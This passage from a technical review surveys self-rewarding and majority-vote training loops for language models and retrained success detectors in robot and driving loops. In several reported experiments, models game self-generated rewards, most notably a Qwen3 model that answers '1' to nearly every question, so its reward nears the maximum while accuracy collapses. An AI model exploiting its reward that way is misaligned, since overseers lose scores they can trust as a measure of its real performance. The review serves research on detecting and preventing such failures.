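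The rankings are also some evidence against accumulated bias. Under ordinary self-rewarding, Llama 3's judge kept only 39% of pairs in the same order after one round, and 46% after the next. A judge with an entrenched error should repeat it, but this one reversed most of its preferences, which looks more like instability than reinforcement of particular mistakes.

With CREAM, the figures were 73% and 92%. This doesn't prove that the judge improved, because rankings can be consistently wrong, as with ConsistRM's memory of past labels. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy directly. CREAM's judge was more accurate than the ordinary one, but was right no more than about 70% of the time.

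Part of the benefit came from making the labels less certain. When the researchers set C by hand instead of measuring it, Llama 2 reached 50.0%, close to CREAM's 50.5%. Llama 3 reached 81.3%, compared with CREAM's 83.4%, so measuring consistency seems to have helped Llama 3 more. Because C is an average over all questions, it can't make the label for a stable pair more certain than the label for an unstable one.

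Zhou and colleagues instead looked for agreement within a single round, comparing the model's written-instruction judgments with its probability-based scores. When both methods gave the same preference, it was right more often than either method alone, which makes agreement a useful filter. But without training to keep the two methods consistent, the accuracy of these shared preferences fell over the rounds for Mistral 7B Instruct, even on a fixed benchmark.

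### Preferred and rejected answers grow alike

A self-rewarding loop can also run short of bad answers. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds and used GPT-4o-mini to score both answers in each training pair. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Llama's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

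This weakens training because DPO learns from the contrast. Its update has the form

β × (1 − σ(r)) × (gradient for the preferred answer − gradient for the rejected answer)

where a gradient is the change in weights that would make an answer more likely, β is a constant, and σ(r) is the model's confidence in the label. If the two answers were identical, the gradients would cancel and the model would learn nothing from the pair. The paper proves a version of this for answers that are merely similar, treating each text as a point in a smooth space, which is an idealisation.

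The shrinking gap is fairly direct evidence of narrowing, since even the worst answers of an improved policy tend to be decent. A deteriorating judge could also shrink the gap, because a judge that chose at random would produce an average gap of zero. The growing similarity of the answers suggests that narrowing explains at least part of the shrinkage.

The proposed remedy has two parts. The first uses the starting model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scores lower than the current model's worst. The second trains a temporary, more advanced model to supply better answers for use as the preferred ones. The full method trains twice per round, so Wang and colleagues ran it for only two rounds. The table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the win rate before the first round was 6.0%.

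| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| With old failures | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| With old failures and better preferred answers | 19.1% | 29.4% | – | – |

Old failures alone produced almost the whole gain for the same amount of training. The advantage was negligible in the first round, when the current model was still the starting model, and grew as later models diverged from the starting model. A narrowing contrast would produce this pattern. However, ordinary self-rewarding was still improving in the fourth round, so the contrast had shrunk but not disappeared.

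This narrowing doesn't depend on retraining the judge. The full method still beat ordinary self-rewarding when a fixed outside judge scored the answers, so keeping old failures could help even in a loop where the judge never changes. The advantage was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, where the best win rates were 33.7% for the full method and 32.9% for ordinary self-rewarding, so the problem may be less serious in larger models.

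### Comparing a fixed judge with a changing one

In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) compared two kinds of self-judge. In one run, a frozen copy of Llama 3 8B judged the answers. In the other, the current model judged them, so the judge changed throughout training.

In an unusual scoring method, the judge described what an answer had left out, and a separate model measured how similar this description was to the answer. Greater similarity gave a higher score, and an answer with nothing missing got the maximum.

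GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's answers to 1,000 questions with the original Llama model's answers. The model trained with the fixed judge won 52.0% of comparisons and the one trained with the changing judge won 51.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard error of each figure is about 1.6 points.

The result is weak evidence, because neither run clearly improved the model. A judge that chose at random led to a win rate of 49.9%. If the best available labels add only two points, even a badly damaged judge could lower the win rate only slightly.

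In the training records, the loss fell more with the fixed judge (by 0.0059) than with the changing one (by 0.0033). Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a changing judge gives unstable feedback, which would fit the reversals in the CREAM experiment. A lower loss shows only that the model fitted the judge's labels better, and those labels could still be wrong. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, fell twice as much with the fixed judge, so a fixed judge does not necessarily keep the outputs varied.

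### Theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a loop that rewards each answer with the logarithm of the model's own probability of writing it, so the more likely an answer already is, the higher its reward.

Under this reward, the ideal update raises the probability of every answer to some power greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. If the power is 2, the first wrong answer rises to 66% after one update, 87% after two and 98% after three. The right answer falls to 24%, 11% and 2%.

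The main theorem concerns this growing certainty. It counts a question as a failure if the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, where δ is a chosen tolerance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of failures is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × (1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2))

The quantities are:

- n, the number of training pairs per round, and T, the number of rounds
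- κ, the average over questions of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely answer, which is large for an uncertain model
- c, the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its most likely answer to any question
- γ, the smallest gap in log-probability between a model's most likely answer and its second most likely

A model that is confidently wrong on every question can satisfy this bound. The theorem describes how a model becomes consistent with itself, and accuracy improves only if the most likely answer was already right. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an outside preference, but they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. That does not follow from the theorem, since the model in the example above does amplify its biases.

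They attribute the benefit of repeated rounds to the second term shrinking exponentially, so that an uncertain start soon stops mattering. But more rounds can reduce the bound by at most half, because the definition of c includes the starting model, which means κ can't be larger than 1/c and the second term is never larger than the first. The model itself might improve faster than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show this.

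The bound is also very loose for long answers. If a model chooses each of 100 words with 90% probability, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%. With the roughly 4,000 pairs in Yuan and colleagues' first self-judged round, 1/√(nc) would be about 3. Unless γδ is large enough to offset this, the bound on the share of failures exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

Even a tighter bound would apply in practice only if the reward resembled the judges that researchers use, and it probably does not. The reward is an answer's log-probability, which falls with every added word, so it tends to favour short answers. The theory assumes that all answers have the same length, which removes this effect. Judges that follow a written marking scheme tend to favour long answers, and answers grew considerably longer in both Yuan and colleagues' experiment and Zhou and colleagues' repeat of it.

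CREAM's score is closer to the theoretical reward, but it subtracts the starting model's log-probability, so a very likely answer can still score badly if training has made it less likely than it was under the starting model.

Zhou and colleagues ran the closest direct test, comparing this kind of relative score with a written-instruction judge inside the same Mistral 7B model. Across three rounds, the two disagreed on between 48% and 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance. The written-instruction judge was also right only about half the time on a standard benchmark, so its errors may explain much of the disagreement. The two methods might agree more often in a larger model, but for small models at least, a guarantee about probability-based rewards is weak evidence about a loop that relies on written judgments.

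The theory is more relevant where developers use log-probability itself as the reward. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that this can work well on reasoning tasks, sometimes better than a trained reward model. But it reinforces the model's most probable answer whether or not that answer is right, as does a majority vote over many answers.

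## Majority votes as a substitute for correct answers

When a language model attempts the same mathematics question many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is. Majority-vote training uses that answer in place of an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version self-rewarded training, or SRT. Each training step works as follows:

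1. The policy writes 32 solutions to each of 16 questions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most frequent answer to a question becomes its label.
4. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
5. The policy trains on these rewards, and the updated policy supplies the votes in the next step.

This method usually doesn't train a separate judge. A majority vote replaces the judge, and because the votes come from the policy, any change to the policy can also change the labels. Researchers mostly run the method on questions whose true answers they know but keep out of training, so they can check every label and reward against those answers and trace an error from one step to the next.

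Early in training, a wrong label can still leave many of the rewards correct. Suppose 10 of 32 solutions give the same wrong answer, six give the right one, and 16 are scattered over other wrong answers. The wrong answer wins the vote, so 10 wrong solutions get a reward and six right ones don't. But the 16 scattered solutions correctly get a reward of zero, so half the rewards are right. If the policy later gives the same wrong answer 30 times, with one right answer and one other wrong one, only one reward in 32 is right.

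*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this protection weakened in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during majority-vote training, although the share of correct labels stayed near 70%. The model still improved overall, from 27.4% to 33.1% on four tests, but it made only two passes over the training questions.

### From agreement to collapse

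SRT also worked well at first. Shafayat and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three collections of questions, and peak accuracy in each run was roughly double the model's starting accuracy on held-out competition problems. On two collections, peak accuracy matched that from training with true answers. On the third, which had 17,398 questions, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with true answers continued to improve it gradually.

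The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, because identical answers always match the majority vote.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded which answer won each majority vote. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 7,500 questions, with eight solutions to each. By the last 50 steps, nearly every solution gave "1" as its final answer. The average training reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, out of a maximum of 2 (one point for agreeing with the majority and one for a readable answer). Accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

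The model's reasoning could remain sound even after its final answers had become wrong. In one example, the model had to add the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly found −2/3 and −1 and added them to get −5/3, but gave 1 as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues explain how one answer can spread across unrelated questions. The method compares each solution's reward with the others for the same question:

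A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Now let b be a setting inside the model that makes the answer "1" more or less likely on every question. In their simplified model, one group of eight solutions pushes b by an amount proportional to

(1/8) × (sum of A over the solutions that answered "1")

If five of the eight solutions answered "1", each of those five has an A of about 0.77, so b goes up. This makes "1" slightly more likely on every other question too, where it may win more votes. Once all eight solutions agree, every A is zero, and training no longer changes anything.

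The proof shows that a policy that gives the same answer to every question will keep doing so, but it doesn't show that training must end there. A policy that gives different answers to different questions also gets the full reward and stops changing if it always answers a given question the same way, and its answers could all be correct. A model whose majority answers are more often correct at the start may get closer to that outcome. When Ye and colleagues repeated the training with a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, without the total collapse seen in the smaller model.

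A warning sign that doesn't need true answers is harder to find. In SRT, the policy's outputs diverged sharply from those of the starting model when accuracy collapsed. In a ten-pass run by Ye and colleagues, majority voting ended with high agreement and near-zero accuracy, yet the average divergence stayed low. The change was concentrated in the final answer, which is only a few words of a long solution, so a developer who watched only the average divergence would have missed the collapse.

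### Why more votes don't correct a wrong majority

A vote can be wrong because of an unlucky sample or because the policy's favourite answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these cases for a question with two possible answers. If the policy is right with probability p and casts m votes, the chance that the vote misses the policy's own favourite answer is at most

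e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows. More votes help when p is above one half, because the favourite is then the right answer, but they make a wrong label more likely when p is below one half. The table gives the chance of a wrong label in each case.

| Votes | Policy right 60% of the time | Policy right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

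With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several answers. But voting still fails whenever the policy gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. This failure can't be detected from the size of the majority, because a policy can give the same wrong answer every time.

Ye and colleagues tried extra votes in a version of their method, described below. The average test score was 34.4% with eight solutions per question, 34.7% with 16 and 34.4% with 64, while training time rose from about 4.5 hours to nearly 23. They conclude that more votes strengthen false agreement, but these differences are too small to show that. The results do suggest that sampling noise did not limit the method.

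### Measuring noise and self-feedback

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure how wrong the rewards are separately from how closely they follow the policy's own opinion:

noise = average of |reward used − true reward|

self-feedback = 1 − average of |reward used − reward from the policy's own vote|

Suppose five of eight solutions give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, and the right answer is 15. Majority voting wrongly rewards the five solutions that give 12 and withholds a reward from the two correct ones, so the noise is 7/8. Self-feedback is 1, because the reward is the policy's own vote. With an answer key, noise would be 0 and self-feedback would be 1/8.

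If the majority had been right, self-feedback would have been 1 with either source of reward. A high value is therefore a problem mainly when the majority is wrong.

Tan and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on generated arithmetic problems, using true rewards that they corrupted in different ways. As the noise increased, learning slowed, then final accuracy fell, and eventually training collapsed. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones. Stronger self-feedback improved training on questions where the majority was right and worsened it where the majority was wrong.

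Since the researchers set the rewards themselves, the result is good evidence that self-feedback amplifies existing errors. It is weaker evidence about where the errors come from in ordinary majority voting, because noise and self-feedback change together there as the policy trains.

Their remedy is to have several different policies vote, so that no policy's confidence alone determines its reward. This improved results by 6.2% over the best self-rewarding method they compared it with, and came within 3.6% of training with correct answers. The approach resembles co-teaching between image classifiers, and it should likewise help less with mistakes that all the policies share.

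### Changing one part of the loop

As with a frozen judge, a developer can freeze the vote by taking one majority vote per question from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and keeping those labels throughout training. The policy can still learn the checkpoint's mistakes, but answering "1" to everything earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1. If training stayed stable with stored labels but collapsed with labels recomputed during training, the cause would be updating the labels, not the mistakes in the first vote.

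Other interventions still take votes from the current model but deal with the wrong labels instead. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using majority votes as labels. Accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, and the share of correct labels began falling before the drop. When the researchers used the true answers to remove every question with a wrong label, training stayed stable.

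Repeatedly training a policy on its own correct solutions did not cause the collapse, so wrong labels were necessary for it. But removing wrong labels removes both the first vote's mistakes and those that training created later, so this experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The falling label accuracy is better evidence that training was creating new mistakes.

Wang, Lu and colleagues then asked which wrong labels are most worth correcting if a developer can get only some of the true answers. For each question, they calculated A for every solution twice, once with the true answer and once with the vote, and measured the distance between the two lists. In the earlier example of eight solutions, with five votes for a wrong answer and two for the right one, the distance is about 5.3. If none of the eight solutions is right, the true answer gives every solution the same reward, and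 the distance drops to 2.8.

If all eight agree on the same wrong answer, the distance is zero. The policy learns nothing from the vote, but it would learn nothing from the true answer either, because there is no correct solution to favour. By this measure, a true label is most useful while the policy still sometimes gets the question right, and it no longer helps through this kind of training once the mistake is fully entrenched.

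Giving true labels to the questions with the largest distances worked best. Giving the same small number of labels to questions chosen at random, or by how the votes were spread, still ended in collapse.

This ranking requires the true answers, so a developer can't use it to decide which answers to buy. The practical version trains two small classifiers, one to predict whether a vote is right and one to estimate the distance if it isn't. The developer buys true answers for the most valuable of the doubtful questions, up to 20% of the total, and drops the other doubtful ones. This did better than majority voting alone across several models. The classifiers keep learning from newly bought true answers, so unlike the soup-can detector, they have labels that the policy can't influence.

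Ye and colleagues kept the wrong labels but changed what the policy learned from them. Their method, OM-GRPO, still rewards a solution according to how many others reached the same answer, but it updates the policy only on the reasoning before the final answer. The policy therefore can't raise its reward just by making a particular final answer, such as "1", more likely.

Training stayed stable over ten passes, and removing this restriction brought the collapse back. The researchers also tried applying only part of the usual update to the answer. A quarter was safe, half caused a gradual decline, and three quarters caused a rapid collapse. This graded response is strong evidence that updates to the final answer caused the collapse to "1", rather than a general decay of the reasoning.

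On nine tests, the small Qwen3 model averaged 35.2% with OM-GRPO and 35.6% with true answers, compared with 32.6% for the best checkpoint of ordinary majority voting. The OM-GRPO figure includes a further improvement to the vote, in which the model compares pairs of solutions. The restriction prevents one shortcut, but the method still rewards faulty reasoning if most solutions make the same mistake.

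Training also collapsed when Ye and colleagues replaced the vote with each of three existing reward models that score reasoning steps. In all three runs, accuracy fell from roughly 53% to 2% or less within about 40 training steps. The reward models were not retrained, so collapse alone does not show that a model has learned from its own labels.

### A verifier trained on the votes

CoVerRL uses majority votes to train a judge as well as the policy. The same language model solves each question and then checks the solutions. In each step, it writes 32 solutions to a question and takes the majority answer as the provisional label. It then judges whether each of up to eight solutions that reached this answer is correct. The question stays in the training set for that step only if more than half pass.

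For the remaining questions, the model also checks a solution with the least common answer, as many times as it checked majority solutions. Training rewards it for calling the majority solutions correct and the rare one incorrect. When it rejects a solution, it tries to write a better one and earns a reward if the new answer matches the majority answer.

If the majority is wrong and the solutions pass the check, the verifier is trained to approve a mistake. But it sees only the question and one solution, without the vote count, so it doesn't simply learn the majority's errors. To predict the labels, it has to find differences in the reasoning that hold across thousands of questions. Most majority answers are right and the rarest answers are nearly always wrong, so sound reasoning predicts the labels better than any particular mistake does. Scattered errors then largely average out, as random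 labelling errors do.

The check also keeps some wrong labels out of the verifier's training data, but it has the same limit as the filter in Mutual-Taught. If a faulty argument wins the vote on many questions and looks sound to the verifier, it passes the check, and training then reinforces it in both roles.

The verifier improved during training. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, fell from about 78% to just over 50%, while it continued to reject about 5% of correct answers.

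Even a filter of this quality makes the labels considerably more accurate. If 70% of votes are right, dropping half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones raises the share of right votes to about 82%. Pan and colleagues measured a rise from 75% to 88%, so part of the gain probably came from the policy getting better at the questions. The remaining questions are also easier on average, and discarding a hard question raises label accuracy without correcting any label.

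The verifier's overall accuracy is harder to interpret because the solutions it was checking also improved. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, verifier accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, while the share of correct solutions rose from 50.1% to 76.8%. A verifier that approved everything would therefore have gained nearly 27 points. The actual verifier's lead over that strategy grew from about four points to about ten. On a fixed set of solutions, which avoids this problem, all three models tested improved by 10 to 11 points.

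Retraining the verifier was essential. The table shows the small Qwen3 model's accuracy on the mathematics test before and after it could correct its answers.

| Training | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting only | 65.1% | 65.0% |
| CoVerRL with a frozen verifier | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| CoVerRL without the filter | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Full CoVerRL | 69.0% | 71.9% |

Using a frozen verifier worked no better than using no verifier. Without the filter, the model kept about half of its advantage in first answers and most of its advantage after self-correction. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice at checking and correcting solutions, and a smaller share from cleaner labels.

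Pan and colleagues tried a similar design, combining majority voting with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work. The verifier ended up rejecting every solution, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They attribute this to an imbalance in the examples, since correct solutions tend to look alike while wrong ones vary. CoVerRL avoids the imbalance by using equal numbers of correct and wrong examples, but it also uses a different training algorithm, so balance alone may not explain the difference in results.

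CoVerRL is one of the clearest cases of a judge improving when trained on labels from the policy it judges. But it made only two passes over its training questions, whereas the collapse to "1" happened in a six-pass schedule. The judge still accepted half of the wrong answers, and it is an open question whether these would eventually dominate.

### Does training decline even with a correct grader?

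Perhaps any model deteriorates if it trains on its own output for long enough, however good the labels are. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports evidence for this from competitive programming. Two Qwen 2.5 models wrote programs, and a grader ran each program and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. The grader didn't depend on the models, so their mistakes could not get into the labels.

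Lin trained the models in ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps each. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, ended each campaign on average 17.6 points below that campaign's peak score. With a second training algorithm, the group-relative one common in majority-vote work, the gap was 16.5 points. In one longer run, the score rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps and was near zero by step 200. Penalties for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the drops. Lin's explanation is that training narrows the policy around a few habits that once earned rewards.

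The 17-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the difference between the best score in a campaign and the last one, and the best of 20 noisy scores will normally be higher than the last, even if the model never changes. If scores varied around a constant average with a standard deviation of nine points, the expected gap would be about 17 points.

Other results in the study suggest the scores are noisy. Lin restarted training from the peak of the long run and from a point after the collapse. The first restart ended at 81% and the second at 0%, which Lin takes as a sign that the collapsed model could not recover. But the two averaged 27% and 24% over the 20 steps. Models that had finished five campaigns scored 12.3% on one held-out set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. A larger model that Lin didn't train scored about the same on both sets, at 37.7% and 34.2%.

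The steep fall in the long training run may still be real, since a score that stays near zero is hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single run. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) offers broader evidence of decline from retraining four families of code models on their own programs for five rounds. Every model ended below its starting level on two programming tests, whether the model itself or an outside check decided which programs to keep. An outside check can still let faulty programs through, so these results don't separate the effect of repeated training from that of bad labels either.

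In a more direct comparison for mathematics, Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on the same 17,398 questions with true answers, and accuracy kept improving past the point where training with majority votes had collapsed. Ye and colleagues also found that training with true answers stayed stable over ten passes. Repeated training may do some harm of its own, but it can't explain these collapses, because the runs with true answers repeated the questions just as often.

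## Success detectors retrained inside robot and driving loops

Huang and colleagues followed the loop on the soup-can task and two other tasks through 114 rounds. They used the simulator's records as ground truth, much as an answer key is used to check majority votes, and compared the retrained detector with its frozen copy throughout.

### Three tasks and 114 rounds

The robot arm had to put a can of soup, a packet of cream cheese or a bottle of barbecue sauce into a basket, with one task per run. For its policy, the researchers adapted a large pretrained robot model with a few demonstrations, stopping while there was still room to improve. The three starting policies succeeded in 66%, 75% and 49% of 1,000 test attempts.

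Each round repeated the steps of the soup-can loop, with 300 attempts to learn from and 2,000 training steps for the policy. A statistical test then compared the old and new policies' success rates from 300 further starting conditions. If the test was inconclusive, the old policy stayed in use.

This test used the detector's verdicts in nine runs, three per task. In nine other runs, it used the true outcomes of up to 1,000 attempts from starting conditions the loop never trained on. In both versions, the detector selected the policy's training data and was retrained on its own labels. All 18 runs lasted five rounds, and eight of the runs that used the detector's verdicts for the test continued for three more.

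### How the false-positive rate moved

In the detector-decided runs, the detector accepted 5% of the new policy's failures on average in the first round. The average peaked at 32% in the sixth round, but it did not climb steadily. The rate exceeded 20% in 31 of the 114 rounds.

Runs varied widely around these averages. In the last round, one detector accepted every failure and another accepted none. In round six, one detector accepted all 68 of its policy's failures, while its frozen copy accepted none. If the average gives the eight remaining runs equal weight, that detector accounts for 12.5 of the peak's 32 percentage points. The peak is therefore partly due to one badly damaged detector rather than a general decline.

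A fixed judge can also be much worse than a retrained one. Huang and colleagues scored the same attempts with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose vision-language model that they never trained in the loop. On average, it accepted 28% to 46% of failures, depending on the round, and it did worse than the retrained detector in all but one round.

### A look-alike the detector already accepted

In the earlier round where the policy held the can at the edge of the basket, the retrained detector accepted 65 of 196 failures. The true success rate was 35%, but the rate calculated from the detector's outputs would have been about 56%.

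For the two failures that Huang and colleagues re-scored, the frozen detector gave scores of 0.96 and 0.95, and the retrained detector gave 0.73 and 0.88. Retraining had therefore made the detector slightly less confident that these failures were successes. These are only two of 65 examples, but replaying this round's full test with the frozen detector led to the same decision.

Comparing the detector with five other judges that were not trained in the loop shows how this error differs from one that retraining created. The table gives the share of failures each judge accepted in this round and in a later case where the detector had just been retrained on data without any failures.

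| Judge | Round with the can held at the edge (196 failures) | Round after failure-free data (36 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 42% | 0% |

Most of the judges made some errors on the can at the edge, because its final camera frame differs from that of a real success by only a few pixels. The largest model made the fewest of these errors, but it also rejected 31% of true successes across all the recorded attempts. In the right-hand column, only the detector retrained in the loop made any mistakes, which suggests that retraining caused them.

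### What happens after a round without failures

The 36 failures in the table came from a barbecue-sauce run. The policy had succeeded on every attempt in the collection phase, so the detector was retrained on 300 successes and no failures. The next policy was worse, and the retrained detector accepted all of its failures, while the frozen copy rejected them.

Huang and colleagues count three rounds, all in one run, in which the retrained detector accepted every failure. Only two of these, with 36 and 68 failures, appear in their list of decisions that the frozen detector would have changed. The list leaves out any round where both versions of the detector led to the same decision, and the third round was presumably one of those.

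The detector's labels were almost certainly right in these rounds. The new policies failed in 12% and 23% of their attempts, and in the outside evaluation they did 14 and 23 percentage points worse than the policy they would have replaced, so that policy must have succeeded nearly every time. Narrowing caused the damage, not confirmation bias, so an exact test would not have prevented it.

When every label y is 1, the slope of the loss (p − y) is negative for every attempt, so every update pushes scores up. A detector that accepts everything fits this data perfectly. A retrained detector may keep its old boundary between success and failure for a while, because updates are small when p is already close to 1, but the data has no attempts labeled as failures to maintain that boundary.

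The failures may also have been similar to one another. Each task had 50 starting positions, so the 300 attempts included about six from each. For 93% of starting positions, all six attempts ended the same way. The 36 failures could therefore have come from as few as six starting positions, which makes it less surprising that a detector accepted either all of them or none.

Keeping failures from earlier rounds in the training set would be an obvious remedy, and it worked for self-rewarding language models when Wang and colleagues reused a starting model's worst answers. But in robotics, old failures can be hard to find. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that most public robot datasets contain few failures because researchers collect demonstrations to imitate and filter out the rest. They compared three recent robot reward models with human evaluators. The models ranked pairs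 of attempts correctly 72% to 77% of the time on picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on using tools, where guessing would give 50%. None of the three had trained on its own judgments, so a reward model can lack examples of failure before any retraining loop begins.

### Whether retraining changed which policies survived

Huang and colleagues replayed the test in all 114 rounds with the frozen detector's verdicts. Seven decisions changed:

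| Task and round | Who decided in the run | True change in success rate | Failures accepted, retrained | Failures accepted, frozen | Test result, retrained | Test result, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese, 4 | Detector | −15.3 points | 46% of 89 | 10% | Undecided | Reject |
| Cream cheese, 5 | Detector | −35.0 points | 53% of 97 | 7% | Undecided | Reject |
| Barbecue sauce, 4 | Detector | −13.6 points | 100% of 36 | 0% | Undecided | Reject |
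| Barbecue sauce, 6 | Detector | −22.6 points | 100% of 68 | 0% | Undecided | Reject |
| Cream cheese, 4 | True outcomes | +10.9 points | 47% of 19 | 21% | Accept | Undecided |
| Barbecue sauce, 4 | True outcomes | −3.5 points | 0% of 42 | 0% | Undecided | Reject |
| Barbecue sauce, 5 | True outcomes | +8.2 points | 0% of 35 | 3% | Undecided | Accept |

None of these changes affected which policy a run kept. In the first four rows, the test would have rejected a worse policy with the frozen detector and was undecided with the retrained one. The run kept the old policy in either case. In the last three rows, the detector's result did not affect the run.

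The two cream-cheese rounds in the detector-decided runs are harder to explain than the barbecue-sauce ones. In round five, the new policy failed about a third of its attempts and was 35 points worse than the old one, so the old policy can't have failed often, and the detector probably had few failures to learn from. In round four, the same calculation suggests that the old policy failed about one attempt in seven, so a shortage of failures is a weaker explanation, and wrong labels may have contributed. Round four is the closest the experiment comes to showing confirmation bias in the strict sense, but confirming it would require checking the labels.

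If the loop had been run with a frozen detector, that detector would also have chosen the policy's training data, which the replay doesn't reproduce. The choice would have been similar, though, because the two versions of the detector disagreed on at most one of the 300 collected attempts in 98 of the 114 rounds, and never on more than 12. They disagreed on as many as 68 of the new policy's attempts, so a developer who compared them only on the data used for retraining would have missed the largest errors.

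The detector's mistakes also did limited damage. In the first five rounds of the runs where it decided which new policies to keep, it kept 13, one of them worse than its predecessor, and discarded three real improvements. In nine more runs, the detector still chose the training data, but Huang and colleagues decided which policies to keep using the true outcomes of the same number of attempts. They also kept 13 policies, none worse than its predecessor, and discarded one real improvement.

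The damage was limited partly because a new policy replaces the old one only if it scores better. A detector that accepts everything gives both policies a success rate of 100%, so the old policy stays. A loop that always continued with the newest policy would have kept one that was 23 points worse. That policy would then have collected the next round's data, and both models would have learned from failures that the detector had labelled as successes. Returning to the old policy stops this process after one step, so entrenchment could be more severe in loops without such a rule.

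Huang and colleagues also looked for warning signs that don't require true outcomes. They tested whether any of 48 measurements from one round could predict if the detector's comparison would overstate the new policy's gain by at least 10 percentage points in the next round. The best predictor was the amount of vertical motion the policy commanded. Given one round that preceded such an error and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. This is encouraging but preliminary, because the data contained only 13 such errors and the best of 48 measurements will look useful partly by chance.

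### A policy can get worse without a bad judge

Before the first round, Huang and colleagues trained the soup-can policy for another 2,000 steps on different kinds of data. They measured its success rate before and after:

| Training data | Change in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own successful attempts | −27 points | −38 to −16 |
| The original demonstrations | +31 points | +23 to +39 |
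| An equal mixture | +6 points | −6 to +17 |

In the earlier selection example, copying accepted attempts raised the success rate from 50% to about 90%. The real policy, however, failed more than a quarter of its attempts after training on its own successes. Its success rate fell at all three learning rates the researchers tried, so a poorly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the drop. Training on demonstrations that had gone through the same recording and replay process as the policy's own attempts still raised the success rate by 25 points, so the problem lay in the attempts themselves.

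This means that a decline after self-training may appear to come from a corrupted judge even if every label was right. It also explains why so few new policies were kept here. In the nine runs decided by true outcomes, only 12 of 45 new policies beat their predecessors, although those 12 gained 14.7 points on average.

The researchers left demonstrations out of the main loops because a policy could improve from the demonstrations alone, making it impossible to tell whether the detector's choices had helped. Working systems often mix in demonstrations, so their policies may hold up better than these did.

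### Two ways to retrain a driving critic

In the driving loop, the policy plans a car's path over the next few seconds from recorded camera frames. The benchmark scores each plan from 0 to 1 on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The judge is a critic network that predicts this score without running the benchmark's calculation.

In each round, the policy proposed 20 paths for each of 20,000 new frames, and the critic picked one path per frame. The policy then trained on the picks, mixed equally with recordings of expert driving. Before the loop started, the critic had learned from 20,000 frames with true scores. Huang and colleagues then compared two ways of updating it:

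- **With true labels:** the critic received true scores for the proposals on 2,000 frames from each round and retrained on all the true scores collected so far.
- **With its own labels:** the critic trained further to prefer the path it had picked over the other 19.

The second method turns a slight preference into a firm one, much as rounding did for the soup-can detector. In the first round, the critic updated this way overstated the new policy's improvement by 0.070 (95% interval 0.061 to 0.079), and the test then kept a worse policy in each of the three runs. These policies scored 0.012 to 0.026 worse on frames from Boston, which the researchers had excluded from the loop. When the critic was updated with true labels, the test never kept a worse policy in 15 rounds.

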